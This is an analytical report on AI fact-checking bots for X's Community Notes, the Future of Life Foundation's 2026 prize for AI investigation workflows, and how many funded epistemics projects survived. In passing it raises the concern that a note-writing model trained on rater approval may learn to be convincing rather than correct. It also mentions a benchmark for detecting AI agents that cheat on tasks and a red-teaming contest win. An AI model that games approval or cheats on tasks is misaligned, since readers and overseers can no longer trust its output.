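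Volunteers still have to rate each AI-written note. Purnell found that, among notes that received a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes. Writing notes faster therefore removes only part of the delay. The rest depends on how quickly people with different views look at the note.

### Too many notes for too few raters

Bots could produce more notes than volunteers can rate. This had already happened on a small scale before X admitted AI writers. Fortune (2025) reported that a bot-like account had submitted more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams since 2021, or nearly 30 a day, and that only 3.1% went live. Under X's current formula, an AI writer with a hit rate of 3% could submit about nine notes a day.

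The limits seem to be working. Purnell calculated that volunteers gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X showed, compared with 908 for each human note. Part of the gap exists because AI notes often arrive late and attract fewer ratings. But Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer accounted for 52% of the notes shown in June 2026 while using 22% of all ratings. They also report that the number of notes shown each day has grown by 86% since AI writers arrived, whereas it should have fallen if AI writers were overwhelming the raters.

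Bots could still discourage human writers. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a helpful note had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers saw the AI note and were satisfied. Volunteers may also have stopped looking for posts to correct because a bot usually writes a note first. Purnell found no decline in the number of human notes up to March, but AI wrote a much smaller share of notes then.

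### Shared errors and dependence on X

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. A model that writes thousands of notes can repeat the same mistake in all of them, or overlook the same kind of falsehood every time, whereas one person's blind spot affects only a few notes when hundreds of people are writing them.

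Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, told Indicator in reply that people "clearly value" AI notes, citing the growing number that appear. His reply addresses the criticism that the notes are unwelcome, but not the worry about shared errors. The rating system is good at catching political bias, because raters from the other side will object, but much weaker at catching a mistake that sounds neutral and cites a source such as Reuters. X has also trained one of the Community Writer's models on what raters found helpful, which could teach it to be convincing as well as correct.

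A better answer is that people still write notes on posts the bots miss. In June, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal, and human writers often did well on fast-moving topics. It also helps that Young, Li and Bakker, and X have all published their bots' code, and that Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, shows his bot's daily work in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*. Outsiders can examine these systems for common faults, but they can't do the same for bots whose developers keep their methods private.

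Every independent bot also depends on X. The company decides which posts the bots may see, how many notes they may write and what counts as success. X's own bot, the Community Writer, is now their largest competitor. Miller and colleagues say it follows the same rules and has no private access. But X could change those rules overnight, and a developer with a fellowship-sized budget would have no recourse. The scoring software is open source, and Meta and TikTok have built similar systems, so the method could continue even if X loses interest in it. Young hoped to raise money to take it to other platforms.

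The bots also depend on journalists. Li and Bakker's bot cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, nearly five times as often as human writers. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, argued that Meta should keep paying professional fact-checkers because volunteers rely heavily on their work. If platforms stop funding fact-checking because AI notes are cheap, the bots will have fewer good sources to cite.

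### What readers believe

A view means that X displayed a note on someone's screen, whether or not the person read it, and 700,000 views could come from far fewer than 700,000 people. An approval is more informative, because volunteers chose to judge the note and people with different politics agreed. But volunteers who sign up to assess corrections are probably more interested in accuracy than most readers, and someone can rate a note as helpful without ever having believed the post.

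People may stop sharing a post because they no longer believe it or because sharing it would now embarrass them, so a drop in reposts doesn't necessarily show that beliefs changed. Full Fact cites early surveys by Twitter, as X was then called, in which people were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with a misleading post after reading a note. These surveys are the most direct evidence on beliefs, but they covered notes written by people and recorded what readers said soon after reading them.

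X could test AI notes properly by hiding approved notes from a random group of readers. A week later, it would ask everyone who saw the posts whether the claims in them were true. As a baseline, a third group could get Grok's ordinary answer instead of a note.

The survey should also include false posts that never received a note. *Needs More Ratings* cites a finding that X shows no note on 91% of posts with a proposed note. If readers come to assume that a post without a note is accurate, correcting some false claims could make others more believable.

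## The Future of Life Foundation's 2026 prize competition

On 4 June 2026, FLF announced the Epistemic Case Study Competition, which offered prizes for AI workflows that help people investigate questions such as where COVID-19 came from. Such questions are too big for a Community Note and can take a careful investigator weeks. FLF set aside about $200,000 for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and gave entrants until 19 July.

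The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) thinks that great investigations usually require diligence, an open mind and a lot of time rather than exceptional insight, and that AI can do much of the work. In its scoring guide, *Judging Criteria*, FLF lists some investigations it admires, including Elisabeth Bik's detection of suspicious images in scientific papers, the Data Colada blog's exposure of fraudulent datasets, and the Society Library's map of the dispute over California's last nuclear power plant.

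AI research tools already collect sources and write reports, but FLF thinks the results are mostly useful to the person who asked for them, so the next person with the same question has to start again. FLF wanted workflows that produce a knowledge base, a structured collection of claims and evidence that other people can check and extend. If ten people each spend 20 hours on the same question, they use 200 hours in total. If the first spends 30 hours building a good knowledge base and the other nine each spend five hours checking and adding to it, the total is 75. This saves no time if the other nine don't trust the first person's work and redo it.

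Entrants could submit a written procedure, a working tool, or a common format for connecting separate knowledge bases. FLF wanted procedures demonstrated on at least two of its three test cases, and tools on all three. It also accepted critiques that used counterexamples to show why a promising approach fails, though it didn't expect these to win the largest prizes without further work. None of the earlier programs had offered money for work that showed an idea's shortcomings.

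### One claim in three layers

FLF divides an investigation into three layers, which it calls ingestion, structure and assessment. Suppose a woman wants to know whether eggs are bad for her heart. She has a study, a press release about it, and a newspaper article headlined "Eggs cause heart attacks". In the study, 3% of people who ate eggs every day had a heart attack within ten years, compared with 2% of the others.

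1. Ingestion turns the sources into separate claims. The software records who made each claim, when and in what context. It also recognises that the press release repeats the study's claim in different words.
2. Structure connects the claims. The study's finding supports the idea that eggs harm the heart, and a critic's remark that egg eaters also eat more bacon counts against it. The software keeps the newspaper's claim separate, because "egg eaters have more heart attacks" doesn't mean "eggs cause heart attacks".
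3. Assessment is the work of deciding what to believe and what to look up next. The three sources count as one piece of evidence, since two of them only report the third. The crux is whether bacon explains the difference, so the most useful next step is to find out how much bacon people in the study ate.

Suppose the researchers then publish those figures. Among bacon eaters, 4% had a heart attack, compared with 1% of everyone else, and eggs made no difference within either group. Two-thirds of the egg eaters ate bacon, but only one-third of the others did. The expected rates are therefore:

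- Egg eaters: (2/3 × 4%) + (1/3 × 1%) = 3%
- Others: (1/3 × 4%) + (2/3 × 1%) = 2%

Bacon accounts for the whole difference. Someone with only a written summary saying that eggs are risky might not know which sentences to change. In a knowledge base, they could attach the new figures to the bacon objection and follow the links to every conclusion that depends on it.

FLF suggested keeping the layers somewhat separate so that people could share and combine their work. Two people who disagree about eggs could use the same map of the evidence and make their own assessments. But the lower layers are never completely neutral. If the software fails to record the bacon objection, everyone who uses the map will be more likely to blame the eggs.

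### Why the cases differ

COVID-19's origin is the most contested of the three cases. In early 2024, Saar Wilf debated Peter Miller for $100,000 over whether the virus came from a laboratory or passed naturally from animals to people. Wilf founded Rootclaim, which uses probabilities to analyse disputed questions. After more than 15 hours of argument, the two judges, a microbiologist and an applied mathematician, decided firmly in favour of a natural origin. Rootclaim thought it had lost partly because the format favoured the debater who had memorised more about the subject. A good knowledge base would reduce that advantage, because either side could look things up.

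Six Bayesian analyses of the same evidence differed by 23 orders of magnitude, a factor of 10²³. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with the odds between two theories and, for each piece of evidence, multiplies them by how much better one theory explains it than the other. Modest disagreements therefore build up quickly. If one analyst thinks a piece of evidence favours a laboratory origin by 5 to 1, and another thinks it favours a natural origin by 2 to 1, they differ by a factor of ten. If they disagree in this way about 23 pieces of evidence, their final odds will be 23 orders of magnitude apart. A tool that showed where the numbers diverged would be more useful than a seventh analysis.

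The second case concerns fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists consider the question settled, but their confidence is based on a large body of knowledge that few readers can check. Entrants had to identify what the argument depends on and where it is weakest, in terms that a non-physicist can follow.

If an argument that the collider is safe has ten necessary steps and a reader is 99% sure of each, she can be only about 90% sure that the whole argument holds, assuming the possible errors are independent. That is not very reassuring when the Earth is at stake. If a second, unrelated argument is just as strong, the chance that both fail is about 1%, and even then the collider might be harmless. A tool that treated the second argument as ten more necessary steps would make her less confident when she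 should be more confident. The case also tests for underconfidence, because a tool designed to find disagreements may make a settled question look open.

The question about eggs is more ordinary, and FLF left it vague on purpose. Whether eggs are good to eat depends on who is eating them, how many, and what they would eat instead, such as a doughnut or lentils. FLF suggested that working out what to ask can be more than half the challenge. An AI tool that immediately searches for studies might skip that step.

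FLF also planned to judge entries on other difficult cases. This was sensible, because an entrant could spend six weeks adjusting a tool to handle the COVID-19 debate well without making it better at other subjects.

### How judges scored the entries

FLF gave judges seven criteria:

| Criterion | What a good entry does |
|---|---|
| Epistemic uplift | Helps a thoughtful person reason better about the case |
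| Generalisability | Works on different kinds of question |
| Compounding and shareability | Produces something that another team can extend |
| Scalability | Improves with better models, more computing power or more contributors |
| Methodological transparency | Explains its method, choices and uncertainties well enough for others to repeat and criticise it |
| Adversarial robustness | Holds up against misleading sources and readers who want a particular answer |
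| Insight | Changes how people think about the problem |

An entry could win a top prize by doing very well on a few of these. "Promising" entries could receive $5,000 to $15,000, "strong" ones $15,000 to $35,000, and "transformative" ones $35,000 to $50,000, but the judges had discretion.

Some of the criteria may conflict. FLF wanted workflows that didn't depend on any single step designed for a person, and hoped they could eventually run with little or no human help. A tool that makes its users form their own judgement, as Vaughn Tan's Confidence Interval does, would have trouble meeting that standard. It might still do well on epistemic uplift, and the judges would have to decide which criterion mattered more.

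Two of FLF's instructions had no counterpart in the fellowship, the Cosmos grants or the hackathon. The first was to compare each entry with a baseline. Before scoring, judges were to see what an ordinary AI research tool, or a careful investigation with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, produced on the same question, and the entry had to be "meaningfully better than that".

The second instruction was "Run it, don't just read it." Judges were to try each tool or workflow on a question they were curious about, which would let them see how it handled a case its builder hadn't chosen. FLF asked entrants for either a demonstration that started within about five minutes on a new computer or a short outline of how the code worked. The hackathon's judges had little chance to discover faults such as the retraction detector's confusion about dates.

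FLF also told judges to value a clear method with a rough prototype over a polished product whose method they couldn't understand. This helps correct the bias towards showmanship that Manifund's organisers had noticed. But judges had to read only about ten pages of each entry and could use AI to decide what else deserved attention, so they might still have missed a serious fault deep in a large knowledge base.

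These rules are a clear improvement on judging a demonstration, but they don't amount to an experiment. A judge who runs both the entry and the baseline knows which is the entry, and may favour it because somebody spent six weeks on it. FLF could remove this bias by showing judges pairs of unlabelled reports. Judges choosing at random would pick the entry's report in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time, so a result that good would be evidence of a real preference. It still wouldn't show whether the entry's reports improved the judges' judgement.

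The baseline also keeps improving, so a workflow that beat the best available tools in July may add nothing to the models released that autumn. FLF's scalability criterion partly addresses this by favouring methods that benefit from better models over those that make up for the weaknesses of current ones.

### The results

FLF announced on 1 October 2026 that it had awarded more than $200,000. If it kept to its limit of $50,000 per prize, at least five entries won money. A search on 6 December 2026 found details of only one award, a "promising" prize of $5,000 for Bruce Lewis's HowTruthful. It did not find the number of entries, the other winners or the size of their prizes.

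Lewis began developing HowTruthful before the competition. Each page of the website shows one statement with a scale from 1 to 5 for rating its truthfulness, and lists the arguments for and against it. Each argument has its own page with further arguments, so readers can follow these down until they reach something they feel able to judge. They then work back up, changing their ratings as they go.

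In *$5,000 and other good things I got from FLF's Epistack contest* (2026), Lewis explained that he had always rejected adding AI because he wanted people to make the final judgement. He changed his mind when he realised from FLF's three layers that AI could handle ingestion and structure, under supervision, while people kept control of assessment. His entry was a set of instructions for an AI agent to turn documents and YouTube videos into HowTruthful arguments, with links to the moment in a video when someone made each claim.

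The AI also has to rewrite statements so that they make sense alone, for example by changing "It looks blue" to "The sky looks blue". This is tedious for a person and fairly easy for a language model, though the model isn't always reliable. An early version of the instructions produced a flawed map of the egg case, and Lewis corrected one branch by hand.

The judges disagreed about the website's interface. Some found its minimalism charming and thought it struck a good balance on usefulness. They also thought that a stronger system behind the interface might turn a personal tool into one for many people. The comments suggest that judges noticed the interface more than the AI instructions Lewis had submitted, though he took them as confirmation of a stronger claim, that the interface matters most. A minimal page that shows one statement at a time may also keep readers from realising that two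 arguments on different pages rest on the same study.

The published comment on HowTruthful doesn't compare it with an ordinary research tool. The prize doesn't show how they compare either, because FLF's lowest tier also covered partial or exploratory work with components worth building on. The award shows that people who had instructions to try the tool saw promise in it. That is stronger evidence than applause at a demo day, but it doesn't measure whether the tool improves reasoning.

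Lewis has since responded to the judges' main suggestion by making arguments easier to share. Subscribers, who pay $10 a year, can publish an opinion and all the arguments beneath it with one click, and other people can reuse the arguments with their own ratings. Feedback also helped an entrant in AI Impacts' 2024 essay competition, who divided a text after a judge thought it might work better in parts.

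### Paying for results or paying for time

FLF's prize fund would have covered the stipends of four to eight fellows for 12 weeks. According to Lewis, roughly 200 people joined the competition's online discussion group, compared with about 40 who attended the hackathon. Joining a group takes much less effort than spending a Saturday at a hackathon, and some of the 200 may only have wanted to watch. But if even a quarter of them entered, FLF saw the work of more people than it had supported through the fellowship.

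Prizes are good at reaching people a selection committee would miss, because entrants need no CV or interview and the funder doesn't have to guess who will finish. Lewis had sometimes wondered whether HowTruthful interested anyone beyond himself and a handful of others. He found the prize "super validating", and he met people who are still improving their projects. However, an open contest reaches only people who hear about it, and Lewis isn't a complete outsider, since he writes on LessWrong, one of the forums where FLF advertised the competition.

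Entrants bear the risk. At the fellowship's lowest rate, about $2,100 a week, someone who worked full time from the announcement to the deadline would have earned about $13,400. To earn as much on average from the competition, they would have needed a two-in-three chance of winning a $20,000 prize. Lewis's $5,000 would have covered less than two and a half weeks at the fellowship rate. The competition therefore suited people who already had a tool, a salary or savings, and people who enjoyed the work enough to do it unpaid.

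The competition also suited people who were free that summer. One reader of FLF's announcement on LessWrong, who had a fair amount of experience using language models for factual research, was considering a short sabbatical to experiment with them on projects of this kind. The reader asked whether FLF would accept later entries because the 19 July deadline was "too soon for me". A stipend alone wouldn't have solved this, since FLF's fellowship also had fixed dates, but a second deadline a few months later might have.

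FLF reduced the risk somewhat by offering early feedback. Anyone who submitted a plan or an incomplete version by 21 June could find out whether the work seemed on track for a prize, with four weeks left to improve it or stop. Small payments for the best plans would have helped more. For example, FLF could have given 20 people $2,000 each at that stage and still had $160,000 for prizes. It would have needed to choose them quickly, and some would have produced nothing, but people without savings would have had a better chance of finishing.

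A funder that pays only after seeing the work avoids spending money on failures. But many entrants may build nearly the same thing without knowing it, and the losers go unpaid for their time. FLF tried to limit this by connecting participants with one another. Prizes also favour work that an entrant can finish and a judge can appreciate by a deadline. A tool that a city council must use for six months before anyone can tell whether it helps would do badly in a competition like this one, even if it turned out to be the most useful. A stipend suits that kind of project better.

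Funders can use the two methods in sequence. FLF expected to fund some entrants to continue their work, and estimated a 75% chance that a $50,000 winner would receive an offer of further paid work. The competition would then serve the same purpose as the fellowship's application form, but FLF would judge finished work instead of proposals. This is a better way to choose people for a long project, as long as people who couldn't afford to enter can apply another way.

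It is unclear whether FLF will offer them a fellowship. As of early 2026, FLF was still unsure about running more fellowships, according to Forethought's newsletter. Ben Goldhaber, who directed the first fellowship, had left FLF by the time it announced the competition in June. When FLF announced the awards in October, it said it was "still investing in this space" but did not mention fellowships, and the search in December found no later statement about them.

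## How many projects survived

A prototype's website can stay online for years after everyone has stopped using it, and an idea can become part of another product after the original code has disappeared. The number of survivors therefore depends on what counts as survival. A useful scale has five steps:

1. The page or code still opens.
2. Someone has changed it in the last six months.
3. People outside the team use it.
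4. The work continues inside another product, a paper or a venture.
5. An organisation with staff or money runs it.

Projects don't have to pass these steps in order. Brandon Duderstadt's language model TLM-1 reached the fourth step when a conference accepted the paper about it, whether or not anyone else uses the model. Oliver Habryka's instructions for a less flattering chatbot could stay useful for a year without changes, and so pass the third step while failing the second. The first step is the weakest evidence that a project survived, because a small website costs little or nothing to keep online.

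### How often hackathon projects continue

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, records the date of every change, so researchers can check whether work on a project continued after a hackathon. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, studied 592 projects from hackathons held in April and May 2018. They found the projects on Devpost, where hackathon teams present their work, and looked at the code again six months later. About 35% of the projects had at least one change after the event. The share fell to 17% by the sixth day and 3.55% after five months.

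McIntosh and Hardin did a larger study of 11,889 projects from American student hackathons in 2018 and 2019. Only 7% of the projects were still active six months after the event, according to Wilson (2021), in *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* About 77% of all changes came in the first week.

If the nine projects at the AI for Epistemics hackathon survived at the same rate as these, the expected number still active after six months would be between 0.3 and 0.6, and the chance of at least one being active would be between 28% and 48%. So if none survived, that would not mean Manifund and Elicit had run an unusually poor event.

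Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *One-off Events?*, traced code from 22,183 Devpost projects and found that about a third of what teams wrote during hackathons later appeared in other projects, most of them small. The researchers counted only exact copies, so they missed adapted code, but they also counted standard template files that people copy without much thought. The figure is a share of code, not of projects, so it can't be compared with the 7%. It does show that a project can fail the second step and still contribute at the fourth.

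Plans to continue are a poor guide to what happens. More than half of the teams in the study by Nolte and colleagues described concrete plans for further work. *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) describes a much smaller study of five teams, in which about 70% of members said they intended to continue, but none of the original members were going to be involved in the work that followed. Two other groups each planned to take over a project, one because it had already wanted to build something similar and the other because the project suited its existing product.

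*How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020) notes that many participants never want to continue their projects. It advises organisers to identify the few who do and focus support on them.

Prizes seem to help only briefly. In the 2018 data, teams that won one of a small number of prizes were more likely to continue their project in the following week. If the same relationship held for three prizes among nine projects, winning would multiply the odds of continuing that week by about 3.5. But winning did not predict which projects would last for months. The projects that did last tended to have plans to find users or funding, and team members with varied skills that matched the project's needs. Projects with very intense work in the first week were less likely to last.

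These rates may not apply well to a hackathon for professionals. Halmans, Paganini and colleagues (2026) warn in *HackRep* that Devpost mainly covers university events. They collected 100,356 hackathon projects directly from GitHub, and only 2,307 were also among the nearly 83,000 Devpost projects they used for comparison. The continuation studies also used projects from before AI coding agents, which make it easier to maintain an old prototype but also easier to abandon one and build a new version later.

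### The nine hackathon projects

When Manifund published the projects in March 2025, six of them had material that anyone could open. Symphronesis had public code, and the retraction detector had both code and a working website. Manifund Eval and Artificial Collective Intelligence had demonstration sites. Tilman Bayer shared slides about his double cruxes, and Habryka shared his instructions. Question Generator and Squaretable had recorded demonstrations but no links to the tools. Raymond Arnold had not released Thought Logger and Cyborg Extension but invited people to email him to try them.

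Two of these projects were used or updated after the event. Readers tried the retraction detector, with mixed results, and Habryka made some changes to his instructions, though he hadn't tried to make them work with the newer OpenAI model he mostly used by then. This evidence is from 2025, so it doesn't show what happened to either project in 2026.

The retraction detector had the clearest way to continue, because some people were interested in building it into Elicit. In the 2019 study of five teams, the projects that continued did so by joining another group's plans or product. If Elicit adopted the detector, the project would reach the fourth and fifth steps at once, even if its original website stopped working. But Chen mentioned only interest, not a commitment to release it.

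Arnold's tools existed before the hackathon, so their survival would be weak evidence of the event's effect. It is unknown whether the other eight projects survived. Based on the general research, most of them are probably inactive, but that research can't establish whether any particular project is.

### What happened to the fellows' projects

FLF's fellowship produced more than 25 projects. The table covers 16 of them, three of which were already under way when the fellowship began.

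| Project | Evidence of later work | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeliberationBench | A paper, and a new nonprofit called Sophron Research | 2026 |
| Deep Future | Its website was online and Gordon Brander was still developing it | Early 2026 |
| Community Notes bot | Its notes had reportedly reached 2.5 million views | Early 2026 |
| Chord | It led to a company called Sylience | Undated |
| Updraft | Robert Gordon extended Winnow, a connected tool | Undated |
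| Epistemic Evals | Gordon used its grades in Winnow | Undated |
| Deliberation Markets, Negotiation Station, Confidence Interval, Evidentry, Pivotal, the semi-automated argument mapper, the Wikipedia tests | Could not be determined | 2025 |
| Sentinel, the Society Library pipeline, Polis 2.0 | Work began before the fellowship | Not counted |

Some of this evidence is weak. The figure for the bot is second-hand, and old notes can keep collecting views after a bot has stopped writing new ones. Deep Future's place in the table is based partly on a reply in Forethought's newsletter, which recommended its website to a reader who wanted an example of AI scenario planning. The recommendation shows that somebody thought the site was worth visiting, but not how many people used it.

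Confidence Interval is a good example of why a project shouldn't be counted as dead just because it has posted no recent updates. In 2025, Vaughn Tan had 44 outside testers and an offer from one organisation to buy access, which is better evidence of demand than there is for several projects higher in the table. He may have found more institutions since then, or he may have stopped. Assuming he had stopped would bias the count towards projects that post updates, whether or not they are useful.

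The three older projects need separate treatment for a different reason. The Society Library, Sentinel and the nonprofit that maintains Polis all existed before July 2025, so their projects would have passed the fifth step before the fellowship started. Adding them to the fellowship's list of organisations would greatly overstate its success at founding new ones.

### Which projects did FLF continue to support?

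The reply in Forethought's newsletter about several 2025 projects continuing, some with FLF's support, didn't name them.

Deep Future, DeliberationBench and the Community Notes bot are the projects most likely to have continued, since the evidence for all three comes from 2026. It is harder to tell which ones FLF supported. The DeliberationBench paper acknowledges FLF's help, but this may refer to the original fellowship. FLF had said it would not directly support for-profit work, so Sylience is an unlikely recipient unless FLF changed its rule or gave non-financial help.

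"Support" could mean a second stipend, a small payment for computing, an introduction to a funder or regular advice. These differ greatly in cost and in what they show about the Future of Life Foundation's opinion of a project. In its original announcement, the foundation called the program an "incubator fellowship", so follow-on funding is an important part of the result. A list of the supported projects, with the amounts, would show which prototypes the foundation still believed in after seeing them all.

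### A sample of the 2025 Cosmos grants

The successes on the Cosmos Institute's website don't show how many of its projects survived. The first truth-seeking cohort is a fairer sample because Cosmos published the full list of 27 projects in August 2025, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Two of the 27 show signs of activity from 2026. Duderstadt's TLM-1 led to a conference paper, and the Cosmos Institute gave him a second grant for a model that traces how beliefs and phrases spread online. Steven Molotnikov's Perplex itself did not survive, but its grant apparently paid for Priori instead, and Cosmos was inviting people to sign up for Priori in 2026.

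Another two projects came from people who already had an organisation. Seref Yarar was already a co-founder of Index Network, which has the same name as his project. Rose Bloomin, who proposed a bot to make heated online conversations more productive, was a co-founder and director of the Plurality Institute. If the institute still runs the bot, its staff and funding may explain the bot's survival better than a grant of at most $10,000.

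The status of the remaining 23 projects could not be determined. At least seven of them are research on AI systems, such as Kunvar Thaman's benchmark for detecting when AI agents cheat on tasks. A paper would be a good outcome for these, and it would make little sense to judge them by public use. The third step matters most for those of the 23 that are tools for users, including BotBicker, a debate tournament for chatbots, and Concept Tracer, a browser extension for examining a concept's history.

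Some of the 23 produced at least a prototype. In late 2025, Cosmos Institute reported that members of this cohort had shared early versions of interfaces that give users finer control over AI, a way for AI to account for changes in language, and writing tools that preserve the writer's voice. The first two descriptions fit Priori and TLM-1. The third could refer to Authorship AI or Effortful, both writing tools in the cohort. Because these early versions were shared during the grant period, they don't show whether the projects lasted.

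An incomplete name can also make a grantee's later work hard to trace. Cosmos Institute credits a past grantee called Jasmine with a win in OpenAI's red-teaming contest, in which people look for ways to make a model misbehave. It doesn't give her surname, and two women named Jasmine received grants in this cohort for other projects. One of them may have changed direction, as Molotnikov did.

### The count

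The table below is based on the public evidence available in early December 2026. A project counts as "shown to continue in 2026" only if there is dated evidence of activity from that year. A project in the last column may be active, dormant or closed.

| Group | Projects | Existing work or organisation | Shown to continue in 2026 | Undated sign of later work | Could not be determined | Latest evidence |
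|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon, March 2025 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2025 |
| FLF fellowship, July to October 2025 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2026 |
| Cosmos truth-seeking grants, August 2025 | 27 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 23 | 2026 |

The fourth step is easier to confirm from public evidence than the first two, because people announce papers and new companies but not that a website still opens or that a programmer recently fixed a minor bug. Of the eight projects with signs of later work, five reached the fourth step: DeliberationBench, Chord, Epistemic Evals, TLM-1 and Priori, which is now the subject of a research study.

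Of 13 new projects from the fellowship, three to six (23% to 46%) show signs of later work. This is much higher than the rates for ordinary hackathons, but the comparison favors the fellowship. Fellows had 12 weeks, a salary and mentors. The hackathon researchers looked for changes to code, whereas a paper or an announcement is enough to count as later work here. Projects with more publicity are also easier to trace. If none of the other nine new projects continued, the rate across all 22 would be about 14% to 27%.

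### Projects that became organisations

Thought Refractor has the clearest commercial successor, Cheng-Wei Hu's learning startup Wondering. Cosmos Institute reports that Wondering's app reached number two on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. That ranking measures interest at launch, not how many learners came back a month later or whether they understood more than they would have with plain text. Hu's Thought Refractor prototype was also still available in 2026.

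Alex Bleakley's Chord led to a company, Sylience, which puts the project on the fourth step. Placing it on the fifth would require knowing whether Sylience has employees, investors or paying customers.

Campus was a learning tool that gave people complex projects suited to their skill level. It prompted users for information instead of waiting for their questions. Its founder later renamed it Whole Earth AI, wrote a retrospective, and started another company, Primitive. Cosmos Institute describes Primitive as "focused on coordinated intelligence", which seems different from learning through projects.

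Primitive counts as the survival of Campus under the fourth step only if some of the product or its method continues there. But calling Campus a failure would overlook that the founder used a small grant to try an idea, recorded the lessons for others and then chose to work on something else. For a funder that wants people to take risks, this may be a better result than a founder who keeps running a weak product for years because closing it would be embarrassing.

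Sophron Research is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its co-founder Paul de Font-Reaulx worked on DeliberationBench with support from an FLF fellowship and a Cosmos grant. According to Cosmos Institute, his grant work inspired him to start Sophron.

### Who gets the credit?

FLF could reasonably list Sylience and Sophron as organisations that came out of its fellowship, and the Cosmos Institute could list Sophron and Wondering. Adding the two lists together would count Sophron twice, giving four organisations instead of three.

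Dividing credit for Sophron between its funders in proportion to the money each gave would avoid counting it twice. If de Font-Reaulx received a normal fellowship stipend and a typical Cosmos grant, FLF provided between 71% and 98% of the combined amount. But a small early grant can matter more than a large later one if it persuades someone to begin or convinces the second funder that the idea is serious. Dividing credit by money would also leave out the mentors and colleagues FLF offered and the contacts Cosmos offered.

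Each program's effect depends on what would have happened without it. De Font-Reaulx might have founded Sophron anyway, a year later, or with a different purpose. Perhaps either program would have been enough on its own, so that only removing both would have changed anything. He could give a better answer than an outsider, but he might not know, and people are often generous to their funders when asked in public.

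The same problem affects the rest of the table. Duderstadt had already founded a company and led another before his first Cosmos grant, and Hu had worked on NotebookLM at Google. Choosing people who are already likely to succeed is useful, but their success doesn't show that the programs caused it.

### Do competitions and accelerators make ventures last?

Economists use a method called regression discontinuity design to separate the help a program gives its winners from its selection of entrants who would have done well anyway. The last winner and the first loser in a competition are usually almost equally good, so if the narrow winners do much better over the next few years, winning probably caused the difference. The method requires a record of how the judges ranked everyone, including the people they turned down.

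*Do Entrepreneurship Policies Work?* studies 460 startup competitions in 113 countries, with more than 20,000 firms. Winning increased the probability of survival by 64% and later funding by $260,000. If the 64% is a relative increase, a firm with a 25% chance of surviving would have a 41% chance after winning.

For new ventures, the endorsement from winning a competition may matter more than the cash. In a study of 87 competitions, *Reducing information frictions in venture capital* (Howell, 2020) found that winning a round raised the chance of outside funding by about 35%. The benefit was greatest for ventures just above the cut-off that received no cash prize. In the Swiss competition Venture Kick, winning the first stage raised the two-year survival rate by 22 percentage points, but winning later stages had no further effect.

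Investors in those competitions learned something new from the judges' decision. An endorsement from FLF or Cosmos would probably help grantees who approached a city council or a foundation that had never heard of them. It would help less with funders in the field, who often know them already.

Accelerators, which give startups money, workspace and advice for a few months, resemble the fellowship more closely. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) found that money and shared workspace at Start-Up Chile had no detectable effect by themselves, but ventures did significantly better when they also received entrepreneurship training. FLF gave its fellows expert guidance as well as a stipend and an office, which is closer to the successful combination than a grant alone. However, its experts may have taught fellows more about reasoning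 and AI than about finding customers.

Accelerators can also make ventures close sooner. *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* compares about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar companies that didn't attend one. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money. The paper's explanation is that accelerators give founders better information about their chances, so founders waste less on ideas that won't work. In separate research on startup competitions, negative feedback made founders 13% more likely to abandon their venture.

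A low survival rate can therefore mean that a program gave poor support, or that it gave honest advice. Finding out why people stopped and what they did next helps to tell which. If a fellow dropped a negotiation tool after ten diplomats explained why they would never use it, another builder could learn from that. Follow-on funding might have helped a fellow who had eager users but ran out of money.

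These studies are about businesses, and most measure money, employment or survival. None measures whether a venture's customers think better. A reasoning tool could also do a lot of good without earning enough to attract an investor, which was the reason for charitable funding.

### Cost per surviving project

The cost per surviving project depends heavily on how many of the projects with unknown status survived. The low count below includes only projects with evidence from 2026 that they survived. The high count assumes that every new project survived.

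| Program | Spending | Low count | Cost per survivor | High count | Cost per survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathon | $10,000 in prizes | 0 | No figure | 8 | $1,250 |
| FLF fellowship | $1 million to $2 million | 3 | $333,000 to $667,000 | 22 | $45,000 to $91,000 |
| Cosmos sample | $27,000 to $270,000 | 2 | $13,500 to $135,000 | 25 | About $1,100 to $10,800 |

The fellowship's spending is the Longterm Wiki's estimate for the whole program, and the fellowship's high count is based on an assumed 25 projects, three of them older. Including the three projects with undated evidence gives six survivors, at $167,000 to $333,000 each. Counting only the two new organisations, Sylience and Sophron, raises the cost to between $500,000 and $1 million each. Giving Cosmos all the credit for Sophron would leave only Sylience, at $1 million to $2 million.

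Cosmos looks much cheaper on either count, but its grants leave out most of the cost of the work. A grantee with a salary from a university or company can spend months on a project that costs Cosmos $5,000. The fellowship paid people to work full time, so its budget includes more of the true cost. The Cosmos figures also exclude computing credits and the value of Duderstadt's second grant. The two programs are also paying for different things at the fourth step, where a conference paper and a new nonprofit each count as one survivor.

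In the Cosmos sample, the cost per survivor is more than 12 times as high under the low count as under the high count, because the status of some projects is unknown. Cosmos could narrow this range with little effort by asking each grantee, a year after the award, whether the project still works, who uses it and who pays for it. Emergent Ventures already asks its winners for a short report after about a year.

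### People, contacts and ideas

The organisers can reply that software is the wrong thing to count. Chen's case for a hackathon didn't depend on the projects lasting beyond the day. Cosmos Institute said its first truth-seeking cohort was meant to make bold experiments easier and "to accelerate idea and talent development". Wilson makes a similar point about research on hackathons in general. Many participants come to meet people and learn to work on code together, and a project's code history doesn't record either benefit.

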